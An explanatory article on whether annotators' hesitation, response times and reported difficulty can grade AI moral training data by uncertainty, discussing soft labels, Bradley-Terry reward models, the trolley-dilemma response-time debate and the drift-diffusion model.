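# Using human hesitation and reported difficulty as signals of moral uncertainty in training data

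## Moral uncertainty and what a training label can record

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, rather than about the facts of a case. It matters to AI developers because many AI systems learn from human judgments, some of them moral. A developer asks people, called annotators, to judge cases and trains a model to answer as they did. The developer usually keeps only each annotator's final answer, so someone who chose at once and someone who went back and forth for a minute before making the same choice leave identical entries in the data.

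The person's doubt still shows outside the label, in how long they took to answer, what they say about the difficulty of the case, and whether they give the same answer when they see the case again. Whether a developer can use these signs to grade training data by moral uncertainty depends on what the grades should mean, and there is more than one possible meaning.

### From a judgment to a training example

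Suppose someone has to decide which of two patients receives a donated kidney. Patient A has three dependents and has been on the waiting list for one year. Patient B has no dependents and has been on the list for seven years. The patients are otherwise alike.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) gave 20 members of the US public choices of this kind. The patients differed in up to six features: years of life gained from the transplant, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours afterwards, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The first comparison set two features that the participant had just called relevant against each other, as in the pair above. All participants then saw the same two pairs, taken from earlier experiments in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the pair again. In one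 pair, 14 of the 20 gave the kidney to patient A, and in the other, 12 did.

When an annotator picks answer A, the simplest record is the case description plus "A". This is a hard label, which records one answer as simply correct or preferred. A soft label spreads probability over the possible answers, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Surveys that collect moral judgments for AI have mostly produced hard labels. Keswani and colleagues observe that these surveys keep only the scenario and the final response.

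Even when a developer collects more than that, the extra information is often lost before it reaches the model, through majority voting or binarization. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and machine ethical judgments, drew three annotators per item from a pool of five and used the majority answer as the reference, while stating that this was a pragmatic comparison point and not moral ground truth. Under majority voting, a unanimous case and a two-to-one case receive the same label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that collapsing judgments this way pushes models into false confidence on cases that people find ambiguous. In binarization, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers may collect rankings or scores from 1 to 5 and then reduce them to pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" output,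 which discards the size of the difference.

Chosen and rejected pairs are the usual diet of a reward model. This is a model that learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train another model. In the kidney case the outputs might be two chatbot replies to a hospital committee, one recommending A and one recommending B. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for the purpose, turns the difference between the scores into the probability of choosing one option:

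P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which for one hard-labelled pair is −log P(chosen over rejected). This loss keeps falling as the gap in favour of the chosen output widens, and it never reaches a minimum.

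By the formula, a judgment that deserves 51/49 should have a gap of log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, and one that deserves 99/1 should have a gap of log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Hard labels erase this difference. If the scores start equal, both labels push the gap wider by the same amount, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. A soft label p changes the loss to −p log P(A over B) − (1 − p) log P(B over A), which is lowest when P(A over B) equals p. The gap then settles near 0.04 for the 51/49 pair and near 4.6 for the 99/1 pair.

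Hard labels can preserve this information if many people judge the same pair and the developer keeps every answer. If 51 people choose A and 49 choose B, training on all hundred labels still produces a score gap of 0.04. The information is lost when each pair gets only one answer, or when a vote reduces many answers to one before training. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video, offers evidence of this problem outside ethics. It reports that standard Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, as if people had decisively preferred one clip. Its remedy is to include a tie as a possible outcome in the formula.

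Some developers ask annotators to rate preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen output is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe an existing method that converts four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", into soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. They object that these values are arbitrary because they aren't based on any account of how people assign ratings. Moral cases pose a further difficulty because the Bradley–Terry model uses a single quantity, the gap between the two options' scores, to represent both how much better A is and how reliably people pick A. But someone can be quite sure that A is slightly better, or very unsure about a choice in which one option is far worse than the other.

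### Moral uncertainty, factual uncertainty and disagreement

The annotator's doubt might be moral uncertainty, which philosophers define fairly exactly. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces the idea with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

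In their formal framework, a person chooses among options while holding some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Each credence can be a number between 0 and 1. The theories can be whole systems such as utilitarianism or single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, so the framework is usable for ordinary annotators, few of whom have a theory of ethics. The person choosing between the kidney patients might have a credence of 0.7 that the needs of three dependents outweigh six extra years of waiting, and 0.3 that they do not. MacAskill and colleagues add that people need not have credences as precise as these numbers suggest, a caution that also applies to data sets with labels to two decimal places.

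Factual uncertainty differs from moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with Jill, a physician choosing among three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90, so she should prescribe A. Jill has no doubt about what matters morally; she is unsure only which drug is the cure, and a laboratory test would settle that.

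In the kidney case, an annotator may have both kinds of doubt. They may be unsure whether B can survive another year of waiting, which is a medical question, and whether having dependents ought to give a patient priority, which is a moral question that doctors can't settle. Both doubts would slow the annotator down.

Disagreement, meaning different people giving different answers to the same case, differs from moral uncertainty, though work on AI often conflates the two. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a population in which half the people favour judging actions by duties and rules and half by consequences, and they give each approach a credence of 0.5. They acknowledge in a note that credences can also express one individual's confidence. The population reading is convenient for combining the values of different groups fairly, but everyone in an evenly divided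 population may be certain of their own view.

Measures of agreement also fail to show whether annotators were uncertain. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement on which action was preferable was about 0.32 to 0.36 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on what was best for the person in the story was 0.92, so they disagreed mainly about what was right rather than who would benefit. The paper plausibly attributes the low figure to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas, but three people with firm, opposing convictions could produce the same figure as three people who were torn.

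### Three numbers a soft label could hold

A soft label of 0.7 for patient A could therefore mean at least three things. It could be one person's credence that A is the right choice. It could be that person's chance of choosing A on a given occasion, meaning they would choose A about seven times in ten if they could be asked repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. Or it could be the share of people who choose A.

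An annotator's credence in an option, her chance of choosing it, and the share of people who choose it can differ widely. Suppose an annotator, Ruth, has a credence of 0.7 that A should have the kidney. She acts on whichever view she finds more likely and slips about one time in twenty, so her chance of choosing A is 0.95. Most people in her country put waiting time first, and only 40% of people there choose A. The soft label is 0.7, 0.95 or 0.4, depending on what the developer set out to record. The hard label is B if it comes from a majority vote, but almost certainly A if it comes from Ruth's own answer.

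Ruth's credence and her choices can point in opposite directions. Suppose she thinks that if waiting time is what matters, passing over B would be a grave wrong, while if dependents are what matter, passing over A would be a wrong one-tenth as serious. Choosing A then has an expected wrong of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and choosing B has one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If she weighs stakes in this way, she will pick B nearly every time, although her credence in A is still 0.7. Many philosophers think she should weigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example of the intuition, in which a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong is better than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity. Anyone who infers credences from choices has to assume something about how the person turns credences into choices.

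The share of people who choose A is the average of their individual chances of choosing it, so different populations can produce the same share. A share of 60% could come from a population where 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B, or from one where everyone chooses A with probability 0.6. With one answer per person, the two populations look alike. Asking everyone a second time would separate them, since nobody in the first population would switch and about 48% of the second would (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

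*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical model around distinctions of this sort. It treats a label as a true value plus deviations caused by the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and passing conditions such as fatigue. In its examples, which are all factual, two annotators both misjudge an ambiguous claim about coffee and depression, one who lacks medical knowledge is wrong about vitamin D every time, and one accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is but later rejects it. The paper also gives a version in which each annotator has their own true value, which suits moral questions better. However, its treatment of variation within a person as situational noise suits them less well. Someone who changes an answer about the kidney may have slipped because they were tired, as in the Venus example, or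 they may be close to evenly torn, in which case a developer would want to record the change.

A near-even split in a language model's answers is similarly ambiguous. The model's answers can divide evenly under each wording of a question, or they can be consistent under each wording but change from one wording to another. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) measured these two effects separately by giving 28 models 687 clear and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, with each question worded in six ways. Some models that seemed uncertain about clear cases were sensitive to phrasing, while others were uncertain regardless of phrasing.

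In practice, soft labels have recorded several of these quantities. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) lists label distributions across annotators, annotators' own confidence and secondary labels among the richer signals in use. Researchers can also confuse these quantities when they test the trained model. Conventional calibration checks whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) cites a finding that this check mixes up the model's confidence with the variation between human labels.

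Of the three numbers, only the credence describes moral uncertainty as philosophers use the term. A developer can count answers across people and, with patience, across occasions, but has to infer a credence from other evidence.

### What makes a person hesitate

Three signals might indicate moral uncertainty. Response time is how long a person takes to answer after a case appears on screen. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, predicts that closer choices take longer. Reported difficulty is what a person says about how hard the judgment was or how sure they are. Wavering is one person giving different answers to the same case on different occasions.

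All three register hesitation of some kind, and people hesitate for many reasons.

| Cause | In the kidney case | Moral uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| A close call | The reasons for A and for B seem almost equally strong. | Sometimes |
| Conflicting duties | The annotator feels bound to protect A's dependents and to honour B's place in the queue, and cannot tell which duty is stronger. | Yes |
| Indifference | Either patient would be a perfectly acceptable choice. | No |
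| Missing facts | The annotator wants to know how old A's dependents are. | No, factual |
| No view at all | The annotator has never thought about the matter and clicks A to move on. | No |
| Reluctance to be responsible | The annotator is sure that A should have the kidney and dreads turning B away. | No |
| Slow reading | The annotator is working through the patient descriptions in a second language. | No |
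| Distraction | The telephone rings. | No |

A close call is only sometimes a sign of moral uncertainty, because it covers two states of mind. One participant in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues found that the positives and negatives of two patients cancelled out, and used waiting time to decide. A person who is confident that the reasons balance has no moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues define an option as permissible when no other is more choiceworthy, so in an exact tie both choices are permissible, and this person knows it. A person is morally uncertain if they suspect that one side is weightier but can't tell which. Rating scales tend not to distinguish these two states. On Afsharrad and colleagues' scale, the midpoint means either that the annotator finds two responses about equal or that they are unsure which is better.

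Missing facts are harder to separate from moral doubt than the table suggests. Four of the twenty interviewees wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. But someone who asks for the dependents' ages already assumes that young dependents count for more, and may be asking partly to postpone the moral question. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), annotators gave each of 229 acts their best label and a separate yes-or-no flag for ambiguity, which usefully kept self-reported doubt apart from disagreement. For labels of moral intensity, though, the flag could mean either insufficient information or hesitation between neighbouring levels, so it did not separate factual from moral doubt.

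A credence of 0.5 describes someone who gives the two sides of a question equal weight. It does not describe someone who has never considered them and so has given them no weight. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no view a non-attitude. There is some case for labeling it 0.5, since such a person certainly does not know what is right, and having no view could be seen as the deepest uncertainty. But if a number is necessary, a wide range would be more accurate than a point in the middle.

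Reluctance is easy to mistake for doubt because both make a case feel hard. One interviewee chose patient A, citing the difference ten more years would make to a child, and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another liked the idea of a computer doing the "cold math" because it would spare them regret or guilt. Both remarks are about how it feels to make the decision, not about which patient has the better claim. The interviewees may also have been morally uncertain, but a long pause or a high difficulty rating would not show how much of the difficulty came from uncertainty and how much from reluctance.

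Inattention may be the easiest of these causes to detect, given enough data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed annotators who marked texts as positive, negative or neutral over successive batches. Kappa fell from 92 to 60 on a scale of 100. Annotators confused negative with neutral from the start, but in later batches confusion grew between all pairs of labels, and inattentive annotators gave long runs of identical answers. These annotators may hardly have hesitated, so a fast answer doesn't prove that the annotator was certain. This kind of fatigue affects easy and hard items alike, whereas moral doubt should be concentrated in particular cases and recur when a rested annotator sees them again.

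## What response times in moral dilemmas show

A person who answers a moral question slowly may be torn between the answers, or may have had an immediate reaction and then overridden it by reasoning. For some years after 2001, an influential theory in moral psychology encouraged researchers to interpret slow answers in the second way. A developer who thinks slow answers are uncertain will soften their labels in the training data, while one who thinks they are better reasoned might give them extra weight.

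### The switch and the footbridge

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) starts from the puzzle of why people judge two similar dilemmas differently. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say turning it is acceptable. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say this is wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five.

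Greene and colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a much stronger automatic emotional reaction than the thought of hitting a switch. They based a prediction about response times on the Stroop task, in which people have trouble naming the green ink of the word "red" because they can't help reading the word. Someone who judges pushing "appropriate" has to answer against the emotional reaction, so they should take longer than someone who judges it "inappropriate", whose answer agrees with the reaction. In the switch dilemma there is little reaction to overcome, so both answers should take about the same time.

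To test this, they wrote 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not. They classed a moral dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas included pushing the stranger and taking one person's organs to save five others, while impersonal ones included turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet. In each of two experiments, nine students answered the dilemmas in a brain scanner. The response times come from the second experiment. Students took significantly longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate" in personal dilemmas, but there was no significant difference between the two answers in the other dilemmas.

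Greene and colleagues recognized that people might simply be slow whenever they give an unusual answer, whatever it is. They therefore added personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In one, a parent smothers a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not hear it and kill the whole group. Approving answers to these dilemmas were common but still slower than the usual disapproving answers to cases like the footbridge.

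The dual-process theory of moral judgment grew out of this work. The theory attributes characteristically deontological judgments, such as the judgment that pushing the man is wrong even if it saves lives, to automatic emotional responses. It attributes characteristically utilitarian judgments, which weigh the consequences, to controlled reasoning. A slow "push" would then come from someone whose reasoning overrode their emotions.

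### The reanalysis

McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the response times dilemma by dilemma. In a small number of the dilemmas, fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the action, according to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critical review of the theory. When McGuire and colleagues removed these dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared. People were slower on personal dilemmas than on impersonal ones, but approving of a personal harm took no longer than disapproving of it.

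A few lopsided cases can produce such an effect. In an invented example, twenty people judge a dilemma like the footbridge. Ten approve and ten disapprove, each taking 6 seconds. The same twenty then judge a pointless killing, and all condemn it, each taking 3 seconds. The approving answers average 6 seconds, and the disapproving answers average (10 × 6 + 20 × 3) / 30 = 4 seconds. Approval looks two seconds slower, even though both answers took equally long in the only case where anyone approved. A developer who averages annotators' times by answer across easy and hard cases can make the same mistake.

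Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, conceded that the original effect was an artifact of dilemmas in which the harm had no compelling rationale, so that people condemned it at once. He maintained that other evidence still supported the theory, above all an experiment from 2008. Participants in that experiment judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. This is better evidence than the original response times because the experiment used only dilemmas with a real conflict. But it supports the theory only partly, because, as Quinlan and Cohen note, the extra task did not change how often people gave each answer.

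Greene's reply also contains a finding that fits his theory less well. He and his colleagues divided the 2008 participants by how often they gave utilitarian answers. Those who gave many were faster when giving utilitarian answers than when giving other answers, while those who gave few were slower when giving utilitarian answers. Greene suggested that an additional process speeds up utilitarian answers in people who often give them. A simpler possibility is that people are quick to give the kind of answer they usually give.

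### Two tendencies in conflict

Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch Model to Predict Response Times*, developed an account along these lines. They assume that a dilemma pulls a person towards both answers and that the conflict is symmetric, so neither answer has to override the other. To work out how strong the conflict is for a given person, they borrow the Rasch model from ability testing:

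P(utilitarian answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

In a school test, A would be the pupil's ability and D the difficulty of the question. Here A is a person's tendency to give utilitarian answers and D is the dilemma's tendency to discourage them. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a person and a dilemma in place of two outputs. It doesn't imply that the utilitarian answer is correct, and Baron and colleagues point out that they could equally have defined ability as the tendency to give deontological answers. When D is very high, nearly everyone says no, and most of them probably find the case easy, even though it counts as "difficult" in this model.

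Suppose the footbridge has a D of 1.5 and the switch a D of −1.5. Ana, whose A is 1.5, has a 50% chance of approving of the push and a 95% chance of approving of the switch. For Tom, whose A is −1.5, the chances are 5% and 50%. If conflict slows people down, Ana should be slowest on the footbridge and Tom on the switch. Baron and colleagues found this pattern in five existing data sets, with response times longest where A and D matched. People with a low A took longer over the dilemmas with a low D.

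The point where A equals D also allows a fair test of the two accounts. Both answers are equally likely there, so neither can be slow because it is unusual. If utilitarian answers require people to override an emotional reaction, those answers should still take longer. Baron and colleagues found that the two answers took the same time. A later meta-analysis of 26 data sets (Baron and Gürçay, 2017) also found no overall difference at that point. Gürçay and Baron also ran experiments, some of which recorded mouse movements as people chose, and concluded that the two responses are "typically both available and in conflict with each other" (quoted in Quinlan and Cohen).

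Away from the matching point, answers are slow when the model gives them a low probability. If Tom does approve of the push, he will probably be slow to do so. In a population of mostly people like Tom, approving answers would be slow on average, even if approving required no special kind of thought. The same reasoning weakens the control that Greene and colleagues used in 2001. They compared approval of smothering the baby with disapproval of cases such as the footbridge, but the baby dilemma divides people much more evenly, so answers to it may have been slow because the choice was close.

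Tom's case also shows how soft labels can mislead. A developer who sees his slow "push" might lower the label from 1 to nearer 0.5, but Tom would approve of pushing only one time in twenty, so even 0.5 would greatly overstate his support. The developer couldn't tell this from his response time alone and would need his answers to many other cases to estimate his A. Even then, one A per person may be too simple for general moral data, since someone can be strict about killing but relaxed about lying.

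### Inferring the kind of thinking from its speed

Researchers have also mistakenly treated speed as evidence of intuition in research beyond trolley problems. In *Rethinking Fast and Slow Based on a Critique of Reaction-Time Reverse Inference*, Krajbich and colleagues (2015) examined claims that selfish or generous choices must be intuitive because people make them quickly. Once they accounted for how strongly a person preferred one option to the other, neither kind of choice was systematically faster. They could also reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness by changing the options. When sharing costs very little, most people find it easy and do it quickly, but keeping the money becomes the easy choice when sharing costs a lot.

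Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Fast but Not Intuitive, Slow but Not Reflective*. In their experiments, people decided how much to give up to benefit others. Those who gave almost nothing or almost everything decided quickly, while those who chose amounts in between took longer. Generous choices could look either fast or slow, depending on which amounts an experiment included.

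Annotation data make the problem worse, because each annotator usually judges a case only once. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, explain that with one answer per person, a researcher cannot tell whether an answer takes longer to reach or is chosen by slower people. If slow readers happen to favour patient A in the kidney case, choosing A will look like the slower decision. They add that response times of around half a minute always include some deliberation, which is likely to hide any small speed advantage of intuitive answers. Many moral cases that require careful reading would take about that long.

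Their own experiment also complicates the conflict account. They gave 158 students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, along with altered versions of the same puzzles. Students were faster when the tempting answer was correct, as expected if conflict takes time. But when the alteration removed the temptation, they were slower than on the original puzzles, apparently because they had no quick answer and had to work one out. These puzzles had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to ethics. Still, an annotator may be slow on an unfamiliar moral problem for the same reason and end up quite certain.

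### Asking for a first answer and a second

To observe more directly whether people correct their first reactions, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked participants for the first answer that came to mind, then let them think before answering again. According to the dual-process theory, people who end up with a utilitarian answer should often begin with a deontological one.

Quinlan and Cohen report that people gave the utilitarian answer both times in about 74% of cases, moved from the deontological answer to the utilitarian one in about 11%, and gave the deontological answer twice in 10%. About half of the people who began with a deontological answer therefore made the predicted correction, but 87.5% of the final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start. In *Dual Processes and Moral Conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found evidence across three studies that people who give deontological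 answers also grasp the consequences intuitively, without needing slow calculation.

If utilitarian answers depended on slow thinking, hurrying people should make them rarer. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, put 543 people under time pressure and made 559 others wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the prediction. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found fewer utilitarian answers when they limited students' decision time. But in the same work, people answered faster when a dilemma involved more violations of deontological principles, such as intended harm by physical force, and these violations did not predict which dilemmas people would answer slowly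 and disagree about. Time pressure may therefore affect some judgments, though probably not by simply suppressing utilitarian reasoning.

Reflection does not always favour the utilitarian side. *Reflective Reasoning Enhances Norm Sensitivity in Moral Dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but not more sensitive to consequences.

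Even if slow answers did reflect more deliberation, they would not necessarily be better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) gives the right answer by definition. A developer who gave slow answers extra weight would be making this assumption. Greene and colleagues (2001) did not make it, and stated that they had not shown any judgment to be right or wrong.

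### Whether there are two processes at all

Quinlan and Cohen think that the trouble goes deeper than response times. Researchers usually identify a person's reasoning from the answer, so that anyone who approves of pushing counts as a utilitarian reasoner. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this requires three assumptions:

- **Exclusivity:** People use only consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning. Nobody answers at random, or asks what a virtuous person would do.
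- **Prescriptivity:** Each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer. Nobody weighs the consequences and decides against pushing.
- **Infallibility:** Neither kind of reasoning goes wrong. Nobody sets out to choose the better outcome and picks the other option by mistake.

If half of the participants approve of an action and half do not, the usual conclusion that half reasoned in each way depends on the assumptions of exclusivity and infallibility. Everyone might have answered at random if exclusivity does not hold, or used the same error-prone kind of reasoning if infallibility does not hold. The objection also applies to moral labels, because we cannot tell from an annotator's "A" what led them to choose it.

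Quinlan and Cohen also question whether the theory predicted the response times its supporters looked for. If a fast emotional process and a slow reasoning process run independently, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first, the emotional process will nearly always win without interference. Interference occurs only if the person waits for both processes to finish, but then deontological answers should also be slow whenever the processes disagree. Only a particular kind of competition would slow utilitarian answers alone, and the theory does not specify one.

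Defenders of the theory can reply that they never described the two processes this rigidly, as Quinlan and Cohen acknowledge. They can also point to statistical models that estimate a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. Quinlan and Cohen answer that these models still fix in advance which answer each inclination produces, and treat a slip as a sign that the inclination was absent. This criticism seems fair, particularly for anyone who wants to measure uncertainty, because the models leave little room for a person who reasons in one way but does not always reach the same answer.

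In *Dual-Process Moral Judgment Beyond Fast and Slow* (2023), a commentary on work by De Neys, Greene accepts, contrary to his earlier claim, that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still holds that they engage distinct emotional and rational processes. His main evidence comes from studies of people with brain damage. In one of these, according to Greene's earlier reply, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as the comparison group. Quinlan and Cohen respond that the study had only six patients and that other researchers took the same result as evidence against Greene's theory.

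The patients are better evidence for two processes than response times are, though six people is a small sample. Quinlan and Cohen probably go too far when they call the theory unfalsifiable. At least one of its predictions was specific enough for McGuire and colleagues to test, and Greene withdrew that prediction when it failed.

Quinlan and Cohen favour an alternative, psychological value theory, which has only one process. A person choosing between two groups of people tries to save the group they value more, but their sense of each group's value varies from moment to moment. The more the two ranges of value overlap, the slower and less consistent the person's choices are. In this theory, reluctance to push the man is a bias towards doing nothing. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model explains over 90% of the variation in choices and times across several experiments, but Cohen helped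 to develop it, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

A developer does not have to settle this dispute. Close choices would be slow whether two processes compete on equal terms or a single process weighs values. In either case, the developer could not tell from a response time what sort of reasoning an annotator used.

### Similar splits, different times

Cummins and Cummins show that the dilemmas that divide people most are often not the ones they answer most slowly, though one might expect them to be if time indicates a close call. They gave their own sample of students 18 dilemmas from the 2008 study by Greene and his colleagues. The table shows five of the dilemmas, with the share of utilitarian answers and the mean decision time in each study.

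| Dilemma | Greene's 2008 study | Cummins and Cummins |
|---|---|---|
| Crying Baby | 60%, 5.7 s | 40%, 6.4 s |
| Sophie's Choice | 62%, 6.1 s | 41%, 7.1 s |
| Donation | 63%, 4.8 s | 67%, 7.6 s |
| Modified Lifeboat | 71%, 4.5 s | 67%, 3.7 s |
| Modified Bomb | 90%, 7.1 s | 85%, 4.7 s |

In the 2008 study, people split almost identically on Crying Baby, Sophie's Choice and Donation, but they answered Donation about a second faster than the other two. Modified Bomb was the second slowest of the 18 dilemmas, even though nine in ten people gave the same answer. In the later sample, Donation and Modified Lifeboat had exactly the same split, but Donation took twice as long.

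Response time could add information that a count of answers leaves out, especially when each person answers only once. An even split may come from two confident camps that answer quickly, or from people who are each torn and answer slowly. People may also struggle with a dilemma even when nine in ten of them reach the same conclusion.

Response times were much less stable across the two studies than answers were. Donation was the fastest of the three evenly matched dilemmas in the 2008 study but the slowest in the later one. Over all 18 dilemmas, the correlation between the studies was 0.95 for the share of utilitarian answers but only 0.47 for the mean response time. The 2008 figures are therefore not enough to conclude that Donation splits people into two confident groups.

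Some of the instability may come from reading time. When Cummins and Cummins limited decision time, they allowed 200 milliseconds for each word of the final question, or 4.4 seconds on average. At that pace, five extra words take another second, so a one-second difference in response time between two dilemmas could come entirely from the length of their questions.

### Reading a slow answer

In *Effects of Expectation and Speed on Moral Decision-Making*, Ma (2024) looked beyond sacrificial dilemmas by asking participants to rate the morality of photographs from −10 to +10. Fast ratings tended to be more extreme, but limiting people to two seconds did not make their ratings significantly more extreme. In a separate experiment, the ratings people reported as easier were both faster and more extreme. The clarity of the case, rather than haste, seems to explain both the speed and the strength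 of the judgment. However, a photograph can also be unclear because the viewer can't tell what is happening, which is factual rather than moral uncertainty.

Response time is some evidence of how close a choice was for the person who made it. Suppose an annotator usually takes about 10 seconds to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, but takes 25 seconds over a pair whose descriptions are no longer or more complicated than usual. If nothing interrupted her, the choice is more likely than usual to have been close, and the developer has some reason to soften her label. How much to soften it depends on how cautious she generally is and on the model the developer uses for how choices unfold over time, such as the drift-diffusion model.

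The extra 15 seconds do not show that she reasoned more carefully than an annotator who answered in 10 seconds, so her answer should not count for more. They also do not show whether she was weighing consequences or duties, whether she was morally uncertain or found the two claims equal, or whether other people would be divided over the same pair.

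## Recording response times and estimating preference strength

In the drift-diffusion model, the standard account in psychology, a single process produces both a person's answer and their response time. A developer can use the model to estimate preference strength from both, but only after separating preference strength from the person's caution and reading time.

### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose an annotator is choosing between kidney patients A and B. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) divides her response time into stages. The first is the non-decision time, when she reads the descriptions and takes in the question. Its length does not depend on which patient she favours.

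She then weighs the case. Some of the considerations that come to mind favour A, such as the three dependents, and some favour B, such as the seven years of waiting. The model keeps a running total of this evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. After t seconds of weighing, the total is

E(t) = r·t + noise

Here r, the average rate at which the evidence moves towards A, represents preference strength. It is positive if she prefers A, negative if she prefers B and zero if she has no preference. The noise averages zero and has a variance of t, so the total tends to stray further from its average path the longer she thinks.

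She chooses A if the total reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. The number a is her decision threshold, the amount of evidence she requires before answering, and it is high if she is cautious. Her response time is the non-decision time plus the decision time T, the time the total takes to reach +a or −a.

Two formulas follow from this set-up:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

E[T] = a·tanh(ar) / r, or a² when r = 0

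E[T] is the mean decision time, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2ar, so a reward model trained on choices alone cannot separate preference strength from caution. A gap of 2 could come from a quick person with a clear preference (a = 1, r = 1) or a cautious person with a preference half as strong (a = 2, r = 0.5).

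To separate the two, code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then P(A) − P(B), which works out as tanh(ar). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

E[choice] / E[T] = tanh(ar) ÷ (a·tanh(ar) / r) = r / a

When a = 1, preference strength is the average choice divided by the average time. Intuitively, evidence builds up at an average rate of r, so the total when she answers is r·E[T] on average. That total is always either +a or −a, depending on her choice, so its average is also a·E[choice]. Setting the two averages equal gives r = a·E[choice]/E[T], which is the same result when a = 1.

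*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this identity to train reward models. The identity holds for averages over many answers. Dividing a single choice by its own response time would not work, because an answer that happened to be very fast would look like an enormously strong preference.

### A worked example

The table applies the two formulas to a quick person (a = 1) and a cautious person (a = 2).

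| Preference r | Quick: chance of A | Quick: mean time | Cautious: chance of A | Cautious: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | over 0.99 | 1.00 |

When a choice is close, response time is a weak measure of how close it is. For the quick person, moving r from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.73 but shortens the mean time by only 8%. Individual times also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 when r is 0. To separate the two cases by two standard errors, a developer would need about 850 answers per case if they used only times, but about 35 if they used choices.

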